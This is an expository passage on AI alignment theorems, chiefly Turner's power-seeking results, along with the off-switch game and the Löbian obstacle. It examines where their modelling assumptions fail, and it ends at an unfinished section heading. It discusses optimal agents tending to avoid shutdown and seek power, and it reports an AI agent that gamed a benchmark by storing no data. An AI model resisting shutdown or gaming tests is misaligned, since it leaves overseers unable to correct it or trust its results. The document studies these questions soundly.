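# Proved theorems about AI alignment whose modelling assumptions were later disputed

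## What does a theorem about AI behaviour establish, and where can it go wrong?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Some of its best-known results are theorems about idealised agents. Part of their appeal is that any mathematician can check the proofs, so they might settle disputes that intuition cannot. For example, researchers had argued for years over whether intelligent machines would seek power. Some expected almost any capable agent to do so, while others thought the worry came from seeing machines as people. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addressed this dispute with definitions and proofs. Its power-seeking theorems show that, in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

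Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved in *The Off-Switch Game* that a machine has a reason to let a human switch it off if it is unsure what she wants and she chooses rationally. Soares and colleagues examined utility indifference in 2015. This design adds a correcting term to an agent's goals so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a press of its shutdown button. Later theorems established limits on what shutdown designs can achieve. The Löbian obstacle comes from mathematical logic. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, the obstacle is that an agent is inconsistent if it trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning.

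In all four cases the proofs have held up, and the dispute has been over whether the definitions and assumptions describe any machine that exists or is likely to exist. Because mathematical mistakes are ruled out, these cases are useful for finding out where else formal arguments about AI fail.

### A theorem is a conditional

Every theorem has the form "if these definitions and assumptions hold, then this follows". Here, the formal setup means those definitions and assumptions, and the target system means the real or expected AI system the theorem is meant to describe. A correct proof shows that the conclusion follows from the formal setup, but not that the target system fits that setup.

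*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) distinguishes a computer program, the model of the world its designers used to write it, and the world itself. A so-called proof of correctness concerns the relation between the program and the model. Smith wrote that there was no theory of the relation between the model and the world.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the same gap into probabilities. Let X be some catastrophe and A the event that the argument about it is sound. Then

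P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if its argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of a hidden flaw, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the flaw is there. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If a theorem rules out the catastrophe, P(X | A) is zero, and all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has accurate values for that risk, but crude guesses are enough to show that ruling out a catastrophe given the argument does not rule it out altogether.

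### Four places where the argument can fail

A small invented case shows where the flaw can lie. A machine on a hospital ward receives an order for a drug and has two actions. It can release the dose at once, or page a nurse who checks the order first. One order in twenty is wrong. The designers score the outcomes like this:

| Action | Order right (95%) | Order wrong (5%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
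| Release at once | 10 | −90 | 5.00 |
| Page the nurse | 9 | 0 | 8.55 |

The scores form a utility function, which represents an agent's preferences as numbers. If the agent pages the nurse, a correct order scores one point less because of the delay, and a wrong order scores zero because the nurse stops it. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the scores, which for releasing at once is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility, which here is paging the nurse.

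If a share p of orders is wrong, paging is at least as good whenever 9(1 − p) ≥ 10(1 − p) − 90p, which simplifies to p ≥ 1/91. The designers call an action "safe" if it never lets a wrong dose leave the machine. Paging meets that definition, so they publish the theorem that the safe action is optimal if at least one order in 91 is wrong and the nurse catches every wrong order.

A proof might contain an error, so that its conclusion does not follow from the stated assumptions. For example, an author who averages 10 and −90 without weighting them by their probabilities gets −40 and wrongly concludes that paging is optimal at every error rate. With one wrong order in 200, releasing at once scores 9.50 and paging about 8.96. Such errors are common in applied work. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found flaws in roughly 11% of the statistical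 results, most of them from rounding and copying. Software that checks proofs line by line is designed to catch errors in reasoning.

A proof can be correct even though a formal term in it does not capture the everyday meaning of the word. If "safe" means only that the machine never dispenses a wrong dose, then it counts as safe when a patient in shock needs the right dose within two minutes, gets it after twenty, and is harmed by the delay. A machine with no drugs to dispense also counts as safe. Smith gives the example of a programmer who specifies that, given a number C, a program must produce A and B such that A × B = C, and proves that it does. Asked to factor 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The programmer then rules out 1 as an answer, but the program can still return −1 and −14.

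Another kind of error is a false assumption, where the target system does not meet a condition that the theorem requires. For example, real nurses miss some wrong orders. If this nurse misses half of them, paging scores 8.55 − 2.25 = 6.30, which still beats the 5.00 for releasing at once. If she waves every order through, paging scores 4.05 and the designers should prefer releasing at once. The assumption is false in both cases, but it changes the better choice only in the second. Ord and colleagues therefore ask whether a model is adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features with the precision needed, rather than whether it is correct. An author can often work out how far an assumption can be from the truth before the result fails. Here, paging remains the better choice until the nurse misses just under four in five wrong orders.

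Failures of this type can be hard to foresee. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Smith points out that a proof of the warning program would have given no reason to expect this problem, because the proof's model did not include the moon.

The last kind of failure happens after publication, when readers use a theorem to support a stronger or different claim than the one it proves. The hospital cites the theorem in its brochure as proof that its machine pages a nurse. But the theorem ranks two actions by expected utility, and what the installed software does depends on how engineers wrote or trained it. Physics has a famous example of a dispute over what a proof implied, which Dardashti (2021) recounts in *No-Go Theorems*. In 1932 John von Neumann proved a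 theorem that he took to exclude "hidden variables", further facts that would complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected within a few years that he had put the conclusion into his assumptions without justifying it. Two physicists unaware of her objection still called the result decisive in 1963. Three years later John Bell argued that the formal proof did not justify the informal conclusion, and in 2010 Jeffrey Bub replied that Bell had misconstrued von Neumann's claim.

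*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studies programs written by AI agents, distinguishes three gaps. In a requirement gap, the written requirements miss what people want. In a model gap, the assumed environment differs from the real one. In an evaluation gap, a test accepts a program that breaks the requirements even in the assumed environment. These gaps correspond closely to errors in a theorem's definitions, assumptions and proof. A sound formal proof closes only the evaluation gap, and only if the proof checker is correct.

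A single failure can involve two gaps. An AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps each value under a name. It achieved a sixfold gain by storing nothing and regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand. The requirements never stated that the store must keep what clients put in it, and the benchmark was based on the wrong assumption that data would be predictable. Krentsel and colleagues note that fixing either fault would have left the other in place. They have no separate category for misreading, which happens when people cite a proof in support of a further claim.

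### Choices that follow one another

The ward machine decides once per order, but much of the theory about AI behaviour concerns an agent that acts repeatedly. Researchers model this with a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every action in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number at every step it spends there. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

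Take a cleaning robot with three states: the dock, where it collects 1 per step, a corridor, where it collects 0, and a hall, where it collects 2. At the dock it can stay or drive to the corridor. In the corridor it can stay or drive on to the hall, and once in the hall it remains there. Every move succeeds with certainty. Starting at the dock, the two policies worth comparing earn:

- staying put: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)
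- driving to the hall: 1 + 0·γ + 2γ² + 2γ³ + … = 1 + 2γ²/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, staying earns 10 and driving earns 17.2. With γ = 0.4, staying earns about 1.67 and driving about 1.53. The two are equal at γ = 0.5. Only the weight given to future rewards differs between these cases, while the building and the rewards stay the same, so a statement about what an optimal robot does is incomplete without its discount rate.

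Reward functions and utility functions are both lists of numbers, so they are easily confused. In machine learning, engineers train a system on a reward function, whereas a utility function represents what an agent prefers. A trained system need not aim to maximise its reward function, and it need not follow an optimal policy. Much of the later dispute over the power-seeking theorems is about these two points.

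### Guarantees, impossibilities and tendencies

What a false assumption costs depends on the kind of theorem.

The off-switch result guarantees that, under stated conditions, the agent prefers the behaviour its designers want. In the game, the machine can act on its own, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing an action and letting the human allow it or switch the machine off. If she allows the action exactly when it is good for her, deferring is at least as good as either alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves call that condition "untenable" in many situations. When such a condition fails, the conclusion may still be true, as the inattentive nurse showed, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to believe it.

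Some guarantees do not apply to any agent that anyone could build. Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, does reasonably well (under some assumptions) in every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer can run AIXI. An actual agent is smaller than the world around it, so it cannot hold a full description of that world among its hypotheses. According to *Embedded Agency*, this invalidates a number of theoretical guarantees.

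The Löbian obstacle and several of the theorems about shutdown are impossibility results, proofs that certain conditions cannot all hold together. Real systems can escape such a result if one of the conditions does not apply to them. Dardashti stresses that we cannot learn from the result itself which condition to give up. His main example is a 1967 theorem by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula. They proved that the symmetries of space and time cannot combine with the symmetries relating one type of particle to another, except in a trivial way that leaves the two independent. Their paper listed five conditions, and work on the question largely stopped. Within seven years, three groups with other aims had found a non-trivial combination, now called supersymmetry. The weak point was an assumption missing from the list, that symmetries have a particular algebraic structure. The three groups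 used a more general one. Dardashti concludes that such theorems are at first better guides to what to try next than reasons to stop.

Showing that a kind of agent avoids an obstacle does not establish that it succeeds. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle, which affects agents that must prove their actions acceptable, does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not go on to show that probabilistic agents succeed where the proof-based agents fail.

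The power-seeking theorems are about a tendency, which is a claim about most cases in some collection. For the cleaning robot, the collection could be the six ways to assign the rewards 0, 1 and 2 to the dock, corridor and hall. With γ = 0.9, leaving the dock is optimal for four of the six, because a robot that leaves can settle in either of two places instead of one. With γ = 0.4, leaving is optimal for only three.

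Such a count stays correct even if the engineers choose a reward function that favours the dock, but "four of six" is a good guide to the next robot only if the six are about equally likely. Turner and colleagues prove their results for whole families of reward functions, and they acknowledge that the probability of an action being optimal depends on one's prior beliefs about which reward function the agent has. The count also assumes that the robot follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues left it to future work to extend the theory to the learned policies of real systems.

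## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and for which environments?

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some means are useful for so many final goals that a broad range of intelligent agents would pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and its standard examples are staying switched on and acquiring resources. Turner and colleagues set out to prove a form of this thesis for Markov decision processes. They first circulated their paper in 2019 and presented a much broader version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2021. The theorems below come from the 2021 version.

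### Describing a policy by where it spends its time

Turner and colleagues leave the reward function out of the MDP and study how optimal policies vary with it. They describe each policy by its visit distribution, which lists the expected number of visits to each state from a given starting state, with a visit after t steps weighted by γᵗ.

The cleaning robot from the previous section has three visit distributions when it starts at the dock. With γ = 0.9, and the states in the order dock, corridor, hall, they are:

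- staying at the dock: (10, 0, 0)
- driving to the corridor and stopping there: (1, 9, 0)
- driving through to the hall: (1, 0.9, 8.1)

The value of a policy is the sum of the entries in its list, each multiplied by the reward for that state. With rewards of 1, 0 and 2, staying earns 10 and driving to the hall earns 17.2, as before. The environment determines the lists and the goal determines the rewards, so a question about how many options an environment offers becomes a question about a set of lists.

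Some visit distributions are never the single best choice, whatever the rewards. For example, if a robot can stay in either of two rooms, shuttling between them is never strictly better than staying in the one with the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such distributions dominated, and their results can ignore them.

### Optimality probability and POWER

The optimality probability of an action is the chance that some optimal policy takes it when the reward function is drawn at random from a distribution D. D can be any distribution, including one that puts all its weight on a single reward function, in which case the optimality probability is 0 or 1.

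POWER is a property of states. Turner and colleagues start from a view in philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value V\*(s, γ) measures how well an agent starting in state s can achieve the goal that a reward function R represents. They average it over reward functions and make two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

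where E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. They subtract R(s) because the agent collects the current state's reward whatever it does next. The remaining visits add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and the factor in front rescales them to add up to 1. POWER is thus the best weighted average of future rewards that the agent can secure, averaged over goals. One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average.

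Their main example is a small environment in which every move succeeds with certainty. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or enter Off, a terminal state it can never leave. The right branch contains two rooms, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left branch also contains two rooms, but the agent can stay only in the first. If it enters the second, it must return to the first on the next step.

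Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. At Off the agent collects the same reward forever, so the best future average is that reward, which averages 1/2. In a right-hand room the agent can settle in whichever of the two rooms has the higher reward, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. The value for the first left-hand room is between 1/2 and 2/3, because an agent that prefers the second room can be there only every other step.

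| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | stay | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| First left-hand room | stay, or alternate between two rooms | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Right-hand room | settle in either of two rooms | 2/3 | 0.67 |

These figures match the intuition that more options mean more power, but the definition can also give odd results. POWER assumes that the agent always finds the optimal policy, so it credits someone at a lottery counter with the policy of buying the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues raise this case themselves and offer a variant that uses the policies an agent actually knows. POWER also doesn't measure power over people, and they write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Anyone who cites the theorems as showing that machines would take control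 away from humans is confusing POWER with the everyday meaning of the word, an error that checking the proofs would not reveal.

### What "most reward functions" means

Both quantities depend on D. If D rewards only being off, Off has the most POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore shuffle rewards among states to define a sense in which going right is better than going left without depending on one choice of D.

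The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained by permuting which states get which rewards. The orbit of a distribution over reward functions is obtained by permuting the states in the same way. Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members agree with it as agree with the reverse. To compare actions a and a′, they count the members for which a has the higher optimality probability and those for which a′ does, ignoring ties.

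Suppose the cleaning robot cares only about its long-run average reward. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 give an orbit of six reward functions. Leaving the dock is the only optimal choice for four of them, and staying is the only optimal choice for the other two. The rewards 0, 1 and 1 give an orbit of three. Leaving is the only optimal choice when the dock has reward 0. In the other two cases the dock ties with another state, so leaving and staying are both optimal.

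This "most" is weaker than the everyday word in two ways. First, a tied count satisfies it, so it guarantees only that at least half of each orbit agrees or is indifferent. Second, it compares only two things at a time. Turner and colleagues note that even if most distributions give Off less POWER than the left-hand room, and most give the left-hand room less than the right-hand room, these need not be the same distributions, so most need not agree with the whole ranking.

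### Proposition 6.9 and the swap that proves it

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, available in the same state s. Its main condition is that the visit distributions open to an agent that takes a contain a copy of those open to an agent that takes a′. This means that some relabelling of states, which only swaps pairs or leaves states alone, turns every visit distribution available after a′ into one available after a. Two conclusions follow, each with a further condition, and both hold at every discount rate:

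1. If a′ can never lead back to s, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions.
2. If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) in s, then a is at least as probably optimal as a′ for most distributions.

In the example, the relabelling swaps each state in the left branch with its counterpart on the right. On the right, the agent can do everything it can do on the left, and it can also settle in the second room.

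If any reward function R makes going left strictly better than going right, then swapping the rewards of the two branches makes going right strictly better. The best path on the left has a counterpart on the right, which now earns what the left path earned under R. Every path on the left now earns what its counterpart on the right earned under R, which was less than the best left path earned. Off keeps its reward, so if it did not beat the best path before the swap, it does not beat the best path after it. The second conclusion needs its condition for this last step, because if a third action also led into the branches, the swap would change that action's value too.

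Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Within an orbit, it therefore pairs each reward function that favours left with its own counterpart that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left. The argument for POWER has the same form.

Turner and colleagues add a strict version. If a offers something beyond the copy that is uniquely best for some rewards, then it is not true that the reverse inequality holds for most distributions. Under their definition, this means that in at least one orbit, more distributions favor a than favor the other action. This cannot be true of every orbit, because a reward function that gives every state the same number produces a tie.

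The condition is demanding because the copy has to match at every step. The cleaning robot example doesn't meet it, because staying gives the list (10, 0, 0), while leaving can never give a list with one 10 and two 0s, since the robot always spends its first step at the dock. This is why the number of goals that favour leaving could change with the discount rate.

### Where a perfectly patient agent ends up

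Turner and colleagues call the conditions of Proposition 6.9 hard to satisfy. They obtain a more widely applicable result by setting γ = 1, so that only the long-run average reward matters. The relevant lists are now the recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. If the agent settles in one room, its list has a 1 for that room and 0 elsewhere. If it alternates between two rooms, its list has 1/2 for each.

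Theorem 6.13 compares two sets, D and D′, of recurrent state distributions that the agent can bring about from s. (This D is unrelated to the distribution D over reward functions.) Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that the distributions in the two sets share no state with any other non-dominated option. Then, for most distributions over reward functions, ending up in D is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in D′. The proof swaps rewards as before, and the requirement about shared states keeps the swap from changing the value of the other options.

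Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can remain. If the agent can reach another such state, then for most distributions, ending up somewhere other than the first state is at least as likely to be optimal as remaining there. If there is also a third such state, the reverse claim, that remaining is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions, is false.

The corollary is only about where agents stay, so a robot that tends not to idle forever in the middle of a room may still cross it. But an agent cannot leave a terminal state, so if it tends not to end up in one, it must also tend not to enter it. Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a terminal state and conclude that in many such situations average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, when a ghost on the left would end the game at once, the corollary implies that going left tends not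 to be optimal, even with rewards very different from the game's own score.

In the example environment, the agent can remain in four states: Off, the first left-hand room and both right-hand rooms. If the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each of these states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that shutdown is optimal is at most one in four. The agent can also alternate between the two left-hand rooms, which is sometimes better than remaining in any of the four states. For uniform rewards, this lowers the probability that shutdown is optimal to about 23.5%.

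The 2021 theorems imply much less than this. When each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the reward distribution unchanged, so its orbit has one member. Corollary 6.14 then shows only that ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be optimal as shutdown, which is compatible with even odds. Turner and colleagues conjectured that larger sets of options produce stronger tendencies, and Turner and Tadepalli proved this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit favours the larger set or is indifferent.

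The extra strength comes from counting several swaps instead of one. If Off is strictly best, swapping its reward with that of any of the other three rooms gives a reward function that ranks that room above Off. The three resulting functions are distinct because each puts the top reward in a different room. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts of its own that do not, so with n = 3 the share that does not is at least three quarters. Likewise, 500 copies would give a share of more than 99.8%. The paper also aims to extend the results beyond optimal agents, which bears on trained systems.

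### When seeking POWER is a detour

An optimal agent need not seek POWER, as the cleaning robot shows. Suppose the robot is perfectly patient and each place's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From the dock it can still settle in any of three places, so the dock's POWER is the average of the largest of three draws, 3/4. Once it drives to the corridor it cannot go back, which leaves two places and lowers its POWER to 2/3. Staying at the dock therefore seeks more POWER than leaving, but it is optimal only if the dock has the highest reward, which happens one time in three. In the other two-thirds of cases, the robot should give up some of its options immediately and head for the place with the highest reward.

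Turner and colleagues prove the general point with a case that has the same four numbers. The action with POWER 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, and the action with POWER 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3. They explain that POWER depends on the mean of optimal value, whereas optimality probability is more like a median. Alexander Turner, the lead author, has also described the case as a choice of education, an example his co-author Rohin Shah suggested. You can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third and still lets you attend college afterwards. Trade school leaves more options open, but if all rankings of the three careers are equally likely, going straight to college is optimal two times out of three.

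The first version of the paper proved that if one set of paths contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, it is at least K times as likely to be optimal. In December 2019, after Shah and another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, had pointed out a problem with his interpretation, Turner conceded that one link between POWER and optimality was "a bit tautological". To work out how much POWER a set of paths contributes, one must already know how often those paths are optimal, so the theorem could not predict where agents would go. Turner knew of no mistake in the proofs and withdrew none of them, but he softened his claims about what they meant. The 2021 version avoids this circularity because its conditions concern the structure of the environment, which anyone can check before knowing which policies are optimal.

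### Which environments meet the conditions?

The most persistent critic of the 2021 version was a forum commenter named Ofer, who debated it with Turner at length. He argued, with examples, that the theorems apply to a narrower set of environments than readers would think, but he did not claim that a proof was wrong.

One was a one-way street. The agent can stop at any point or drive on to the next, never back, and the last point is equivalent to shutdown. With five stops, uniform rewards and a perfectly patient agent, the numbers are:

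| Current stop | Staying is optimal | POWER if it stays | POWER if it drives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

At each of the first three stops, staying seeks more POWER, but most goals favour driving on. The abstract had suggested that one should expect optimal policies to seek power, so Ofer asked which condition the street violates. Turner answered that staying and driving on lead to overlapping long-run outcomes, because an agent that stays can still drive on later. He then gave a simpler criterion. If two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set tends both to be optimal and to seek POWER. He agreed that the paper should have explained this, and its current text does, describing such a choice as a fork in the road.

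Turner also pointed out that the theorems do predict what happens on the street. Ending up anywhere but the last stop tends to be optimal, and an agent that starts at the first stop drives all the way to shutdown for only one goal in five. Both men were right, because Corollary 6.14 holds on the street but the expectation that agents preserve their options at each step does not.

Ofer drew the general conclusion that the theorems do not apply in states from which the agent can take a reversible action, and may not apply where the environment has loops other than those in terminal states. Reversibility is a problem for Turner's criterion because if the agent can undo an action, everything else it could have done is still available afterwards, so the outcomes it can reach after the action overlap with those it could have reached otherwise. But one of the paper's own results suggests that such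 choices have little effect on POWER. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of the rewards, which is 0.01 for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99.

But Ofer's conclusion is too broad. The POWER half of Proposition 6.9 requires only that the less favoured action does not lead back. The shutdown result also holds, whether or not the other actions are reversible, because an agent that takes an action leading straight to a terminal state can end up nowhere else. Turner said he had concentrated on survival for this reason.

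Ofer's objection about chance is harder to answer. Suppose that one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random and that the state includes the ghosts' positions. An agent that dies at once reaches one particular final screen with certainty. For an agent that survives the next step, the probability is always spread over many final screens, because the ghost could be anywhere when the game ends. Relabelling states cannot turn a certain outcome into a spread-out one, so the larger set of outcomes available after surviving does not contain a copy of the smaller set available after dying. Ofer concluded that Corollary 6.14 never applies in such a game and asked for an example with randomness in every transition to which the main claim does apply. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that irregular randomness can make the condition of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy. They leave "almost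 similar" sets of outcomes to future work.

The tendency to avoid shutdown can hold even where the theorems don't apply, because they give only sufficient conditions. Suppose an agent can choose shutdown or one of two gambles, each of which leads to one of two states with equal probability, and all the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed. Shutdown is then best about 38% of the time, compared with 33% if the two alternatives had certain outcomes. Chance makes the alternatives less attractive because averaging two rewards makes very high values rarer, but avoiding shutdown is still best more often than not. Anyone who relies on the tendency in such an environment has to show it in some other way.

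A dispute over a vase ended less clearly. The paper had used Proposition 6.9 to suggest that optimal policies in a room with a vase tend to avoid breaking it. Ofer replied that every reward function favouring an intact vase has a counterpart favouring a broken one, obtained by exchanging the rewards of intact and broken states. Many other reward functions favour neither. Turner acknowledged that he had underspecified the claim and said he had meant that most agents will not break the vase immediately, since an agent that leaves it whole can do more things later, including breaking it. Ofer did not accept this version either, for the same reason. The paper now includes the word "immediately".

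### Does the count depend on what counts as a state?

Ofer's most far-reaching argument changes the description of the environment without changing its behaviour. It adds to each state a log of every action the agent has taken so far. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, so the state diagram becomes a tree that branches in the same way at every point. The possible futures therefore have the same structure from every state, and if rewards are independent and identically distributed over these new states, POWER is equal in all of them.

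For example, a machine might have two buttons, one of which turns it off, and keep a log of every press. After ten presses there are 1,024 possible logs, and 512 of them begin with the off button. If rewards can attach to any log, exactly as many reward functions favour the logs that begin with the off button as favour the others. Staying on therefore no longer has an advantage, even though the log doesn't change how the machine works. Ofer found it absurd that a harmless log could remove instrumental convergence, and took this as a sign that POWER with identically distributed rewards is the wrong way to formalise it.

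Turner accepted the mathematics but denied that the result was absurd. A reward function over logs can reward any sequence of button presses, so most such functions have no behaviour in common. The goals people want to give machines don't reward arbitrary sequences of button presses. If we carry the original reward functions, which ignore the log, over into the new description, they keep their original tendencies but no longer count as "most" of the available reward functions.

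Ofer responded that a log need not be added artificially. In any deterministic environment that could also run backwards, the present state usually determines what the agent did earlier, so a sufficiently detailed model of the real world might already contain an action log. A security camera would similarly record the agent's actions. Turner answered that a camera stops recording the agent's choices once the agent is destroyed, whereas the imagined log continues to record them. Ofer replied that one could instead imagine the agent shut in a box, still making choices that have almost no effect outside it, and the two did not reach agreement.

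Turner's reply preserves the conclusion for goals that ignore the log, but only by choosing which reward functions matter, and the theorems were supposed to make that choice unnecessary. Whether "most reward functions" favour staying on depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states, and the proofs don't establish which division is right.

Turner and colleagues concede a related point in a footnote. Comparing an orbit to an electorate gives every member the same weight (the counting measure), but in practice, they note, people may be more likely to specify some members than others. Ofer proposed weighting goals by simplicity, so that a reward function with a short description counts for more. Turner answered that anyone could put such a distribution into the definitions of POWER and optimality probability. That is true, but the theorems then imply only that at least half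 of the permuted versions of the simplicity-weighted distribution favour the larger set or are indifferent. They do not show that the original distribution is among them.

The paper's main answer to this worry is informal. Turner and colleagues write that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but that it may be hard to find members of an orbit that do not reward harmful power-seeking. They also suspect that more complex environments make the incentives stronger. The bound that Turner and Tadepalli later proved partly supports this, since more copies mean a larger share of each orbit. However, the bound still weights every member equally.

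### Complaints about the wording

Several of Ofer's criticisms would stand even if the theorems' conditions held in every environment. A reader has to work through about 20 definitions, which build on one another, to learn what the theorems prove, and the paper gave no simple description of the environments they cover. The title could give the impression that the paper proves a core argument for existential risk from AI. He said an influential critic of AI safety seemed to have read an earlier version as a formalisation of the instrumental convergence thesis. He thought nobody should cite the paper as a formal proof of a core alignment argument, though he did not say that the theorems prove nothing useful.

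Turner agreed with the advice about citation but thought it no longer needed repeating, because the paper had changed and he had hedged its claims more carefully than most work he could recall. In the conclusion, for example, Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner granted that they could explain more clearly when the theorems apply. He also granted that an earlier version had badly worded the claim that taking actions which allow strictly more control over the future is "always robustly instrumental".

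Some of the remaining informal claims still go further than the theorems. Turner and colleagues write in their discussion that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". Corollary 6.14 concerns an agent with complete knowledge of a finite environment, in which shutdown is a terminal state and no other agent responds to its actions. Even there, "generally" means at least half of each orbit. They also claim that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they clearly label this a conjecture.

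They also write that many real-world environments have the symmetries the theorems need, but the paper does not prove this. Turner defended the claim with examples: Pac-Man, noughts and crosses, a room with a vase, and SafeLife, a game for testing whether agents cause unwanted side effects. He called this sufficient support for the speculation that most relevant environments qualify, and admitted that SafeLife fits only with "a bit of squinting".

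## Do the power-seeking theorems say anything about trained AI systems?

The 2021 theorems concern agents that follow an optimal policy for some reward function. Modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers called parameters. Engineers train a network by adjusting these parameters until it does well on the tasks they set. The theorems apply to a trained network only if training comes close to producing an optimal policy and the network pursues the reward function its engineers used. Within a year of the NeurIPS paper, Turner had rejected both assumptions.

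### Why Turner stopped treating reward as a goal

In 2021, when the theorems were new, Turner argued against building AI systems that maximise an objective. He told the podcast AXRP that maximising an objective was an improper frame for alignment, and gave the theorems as his reason. In 2022 he also argued that reinforcement learning, the usual method of training by reward, does not normally produce such systems.

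His argument starts from what reward does inside the training algorithm. He mainly had policy-gradient methods in mind. The network gives each available action a probability, takes one of them and receives a reward r. The algorithm then changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in state s. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and α sets the step size.

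Suppose a cleaning robot has one adjustable score for binning a piece of litter and another for walking past, and chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The scores start out equal. If the robot bins the litter and receives a reward of 1, then with α = 0.5 the probability that it bins the next piece rises from 50% to about 62%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 73%. Doubling a reward doubles the change to the network, whereas doubling every number in a utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged.

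Reward therefore strengthens the computation that led to the rewarded action. If the robot binned the litter because it recognised litter, then recognising litter will influence its later actions more. An interest in reward itself grows only if thoughts about reward contributed to the choice. Turner concluded that such a robot would be more likely to come to care about clearing litter than about reward. If it later discovers a button that delivers reward, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to press the button instead of clearing litter.

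One objection is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on an optimal policy. But the proofs require conditions such as trying every action repeatedly, and Turner pointed out that an agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself. Another objection is that training must select for networks that want reward, because it keeps those that earn high reward. Turner answered that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, and few people make that their aim. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded place is the only red object in every training room, training favours agents that head for red objects as strongly as it favours agents that want reward.

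Turner limited the argument to systems that learn a policy directly. Critics objected that this leaves out programs such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go and chess program, which searches through possible moves before choosing one. In 2025 Turner conceded that language models may already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, because they first learn from large amounts of human text, and that the training could then strengthen those thoughts. He thinks the question should be settled by experiment. His argument shows that a trained system need not have its reward as a goal, but it doesn't rule out that some systems will.

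In May 2023 Turner added a note to one of his older forum posts, which had extended the theorems to agents that see only part of their environment. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He said he had confused reward with utility, since reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. He expected the post to mislead readers who had not understood this. He had already added disclaimers about this confusion to the 2021 paper.

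The theorems count the reward functions for which avoiding shutdown is optimal. If training doesn't give a system the reward function as a goal, this is not a count of the trained systems that would avoid shutdown.

### Counting without optimality

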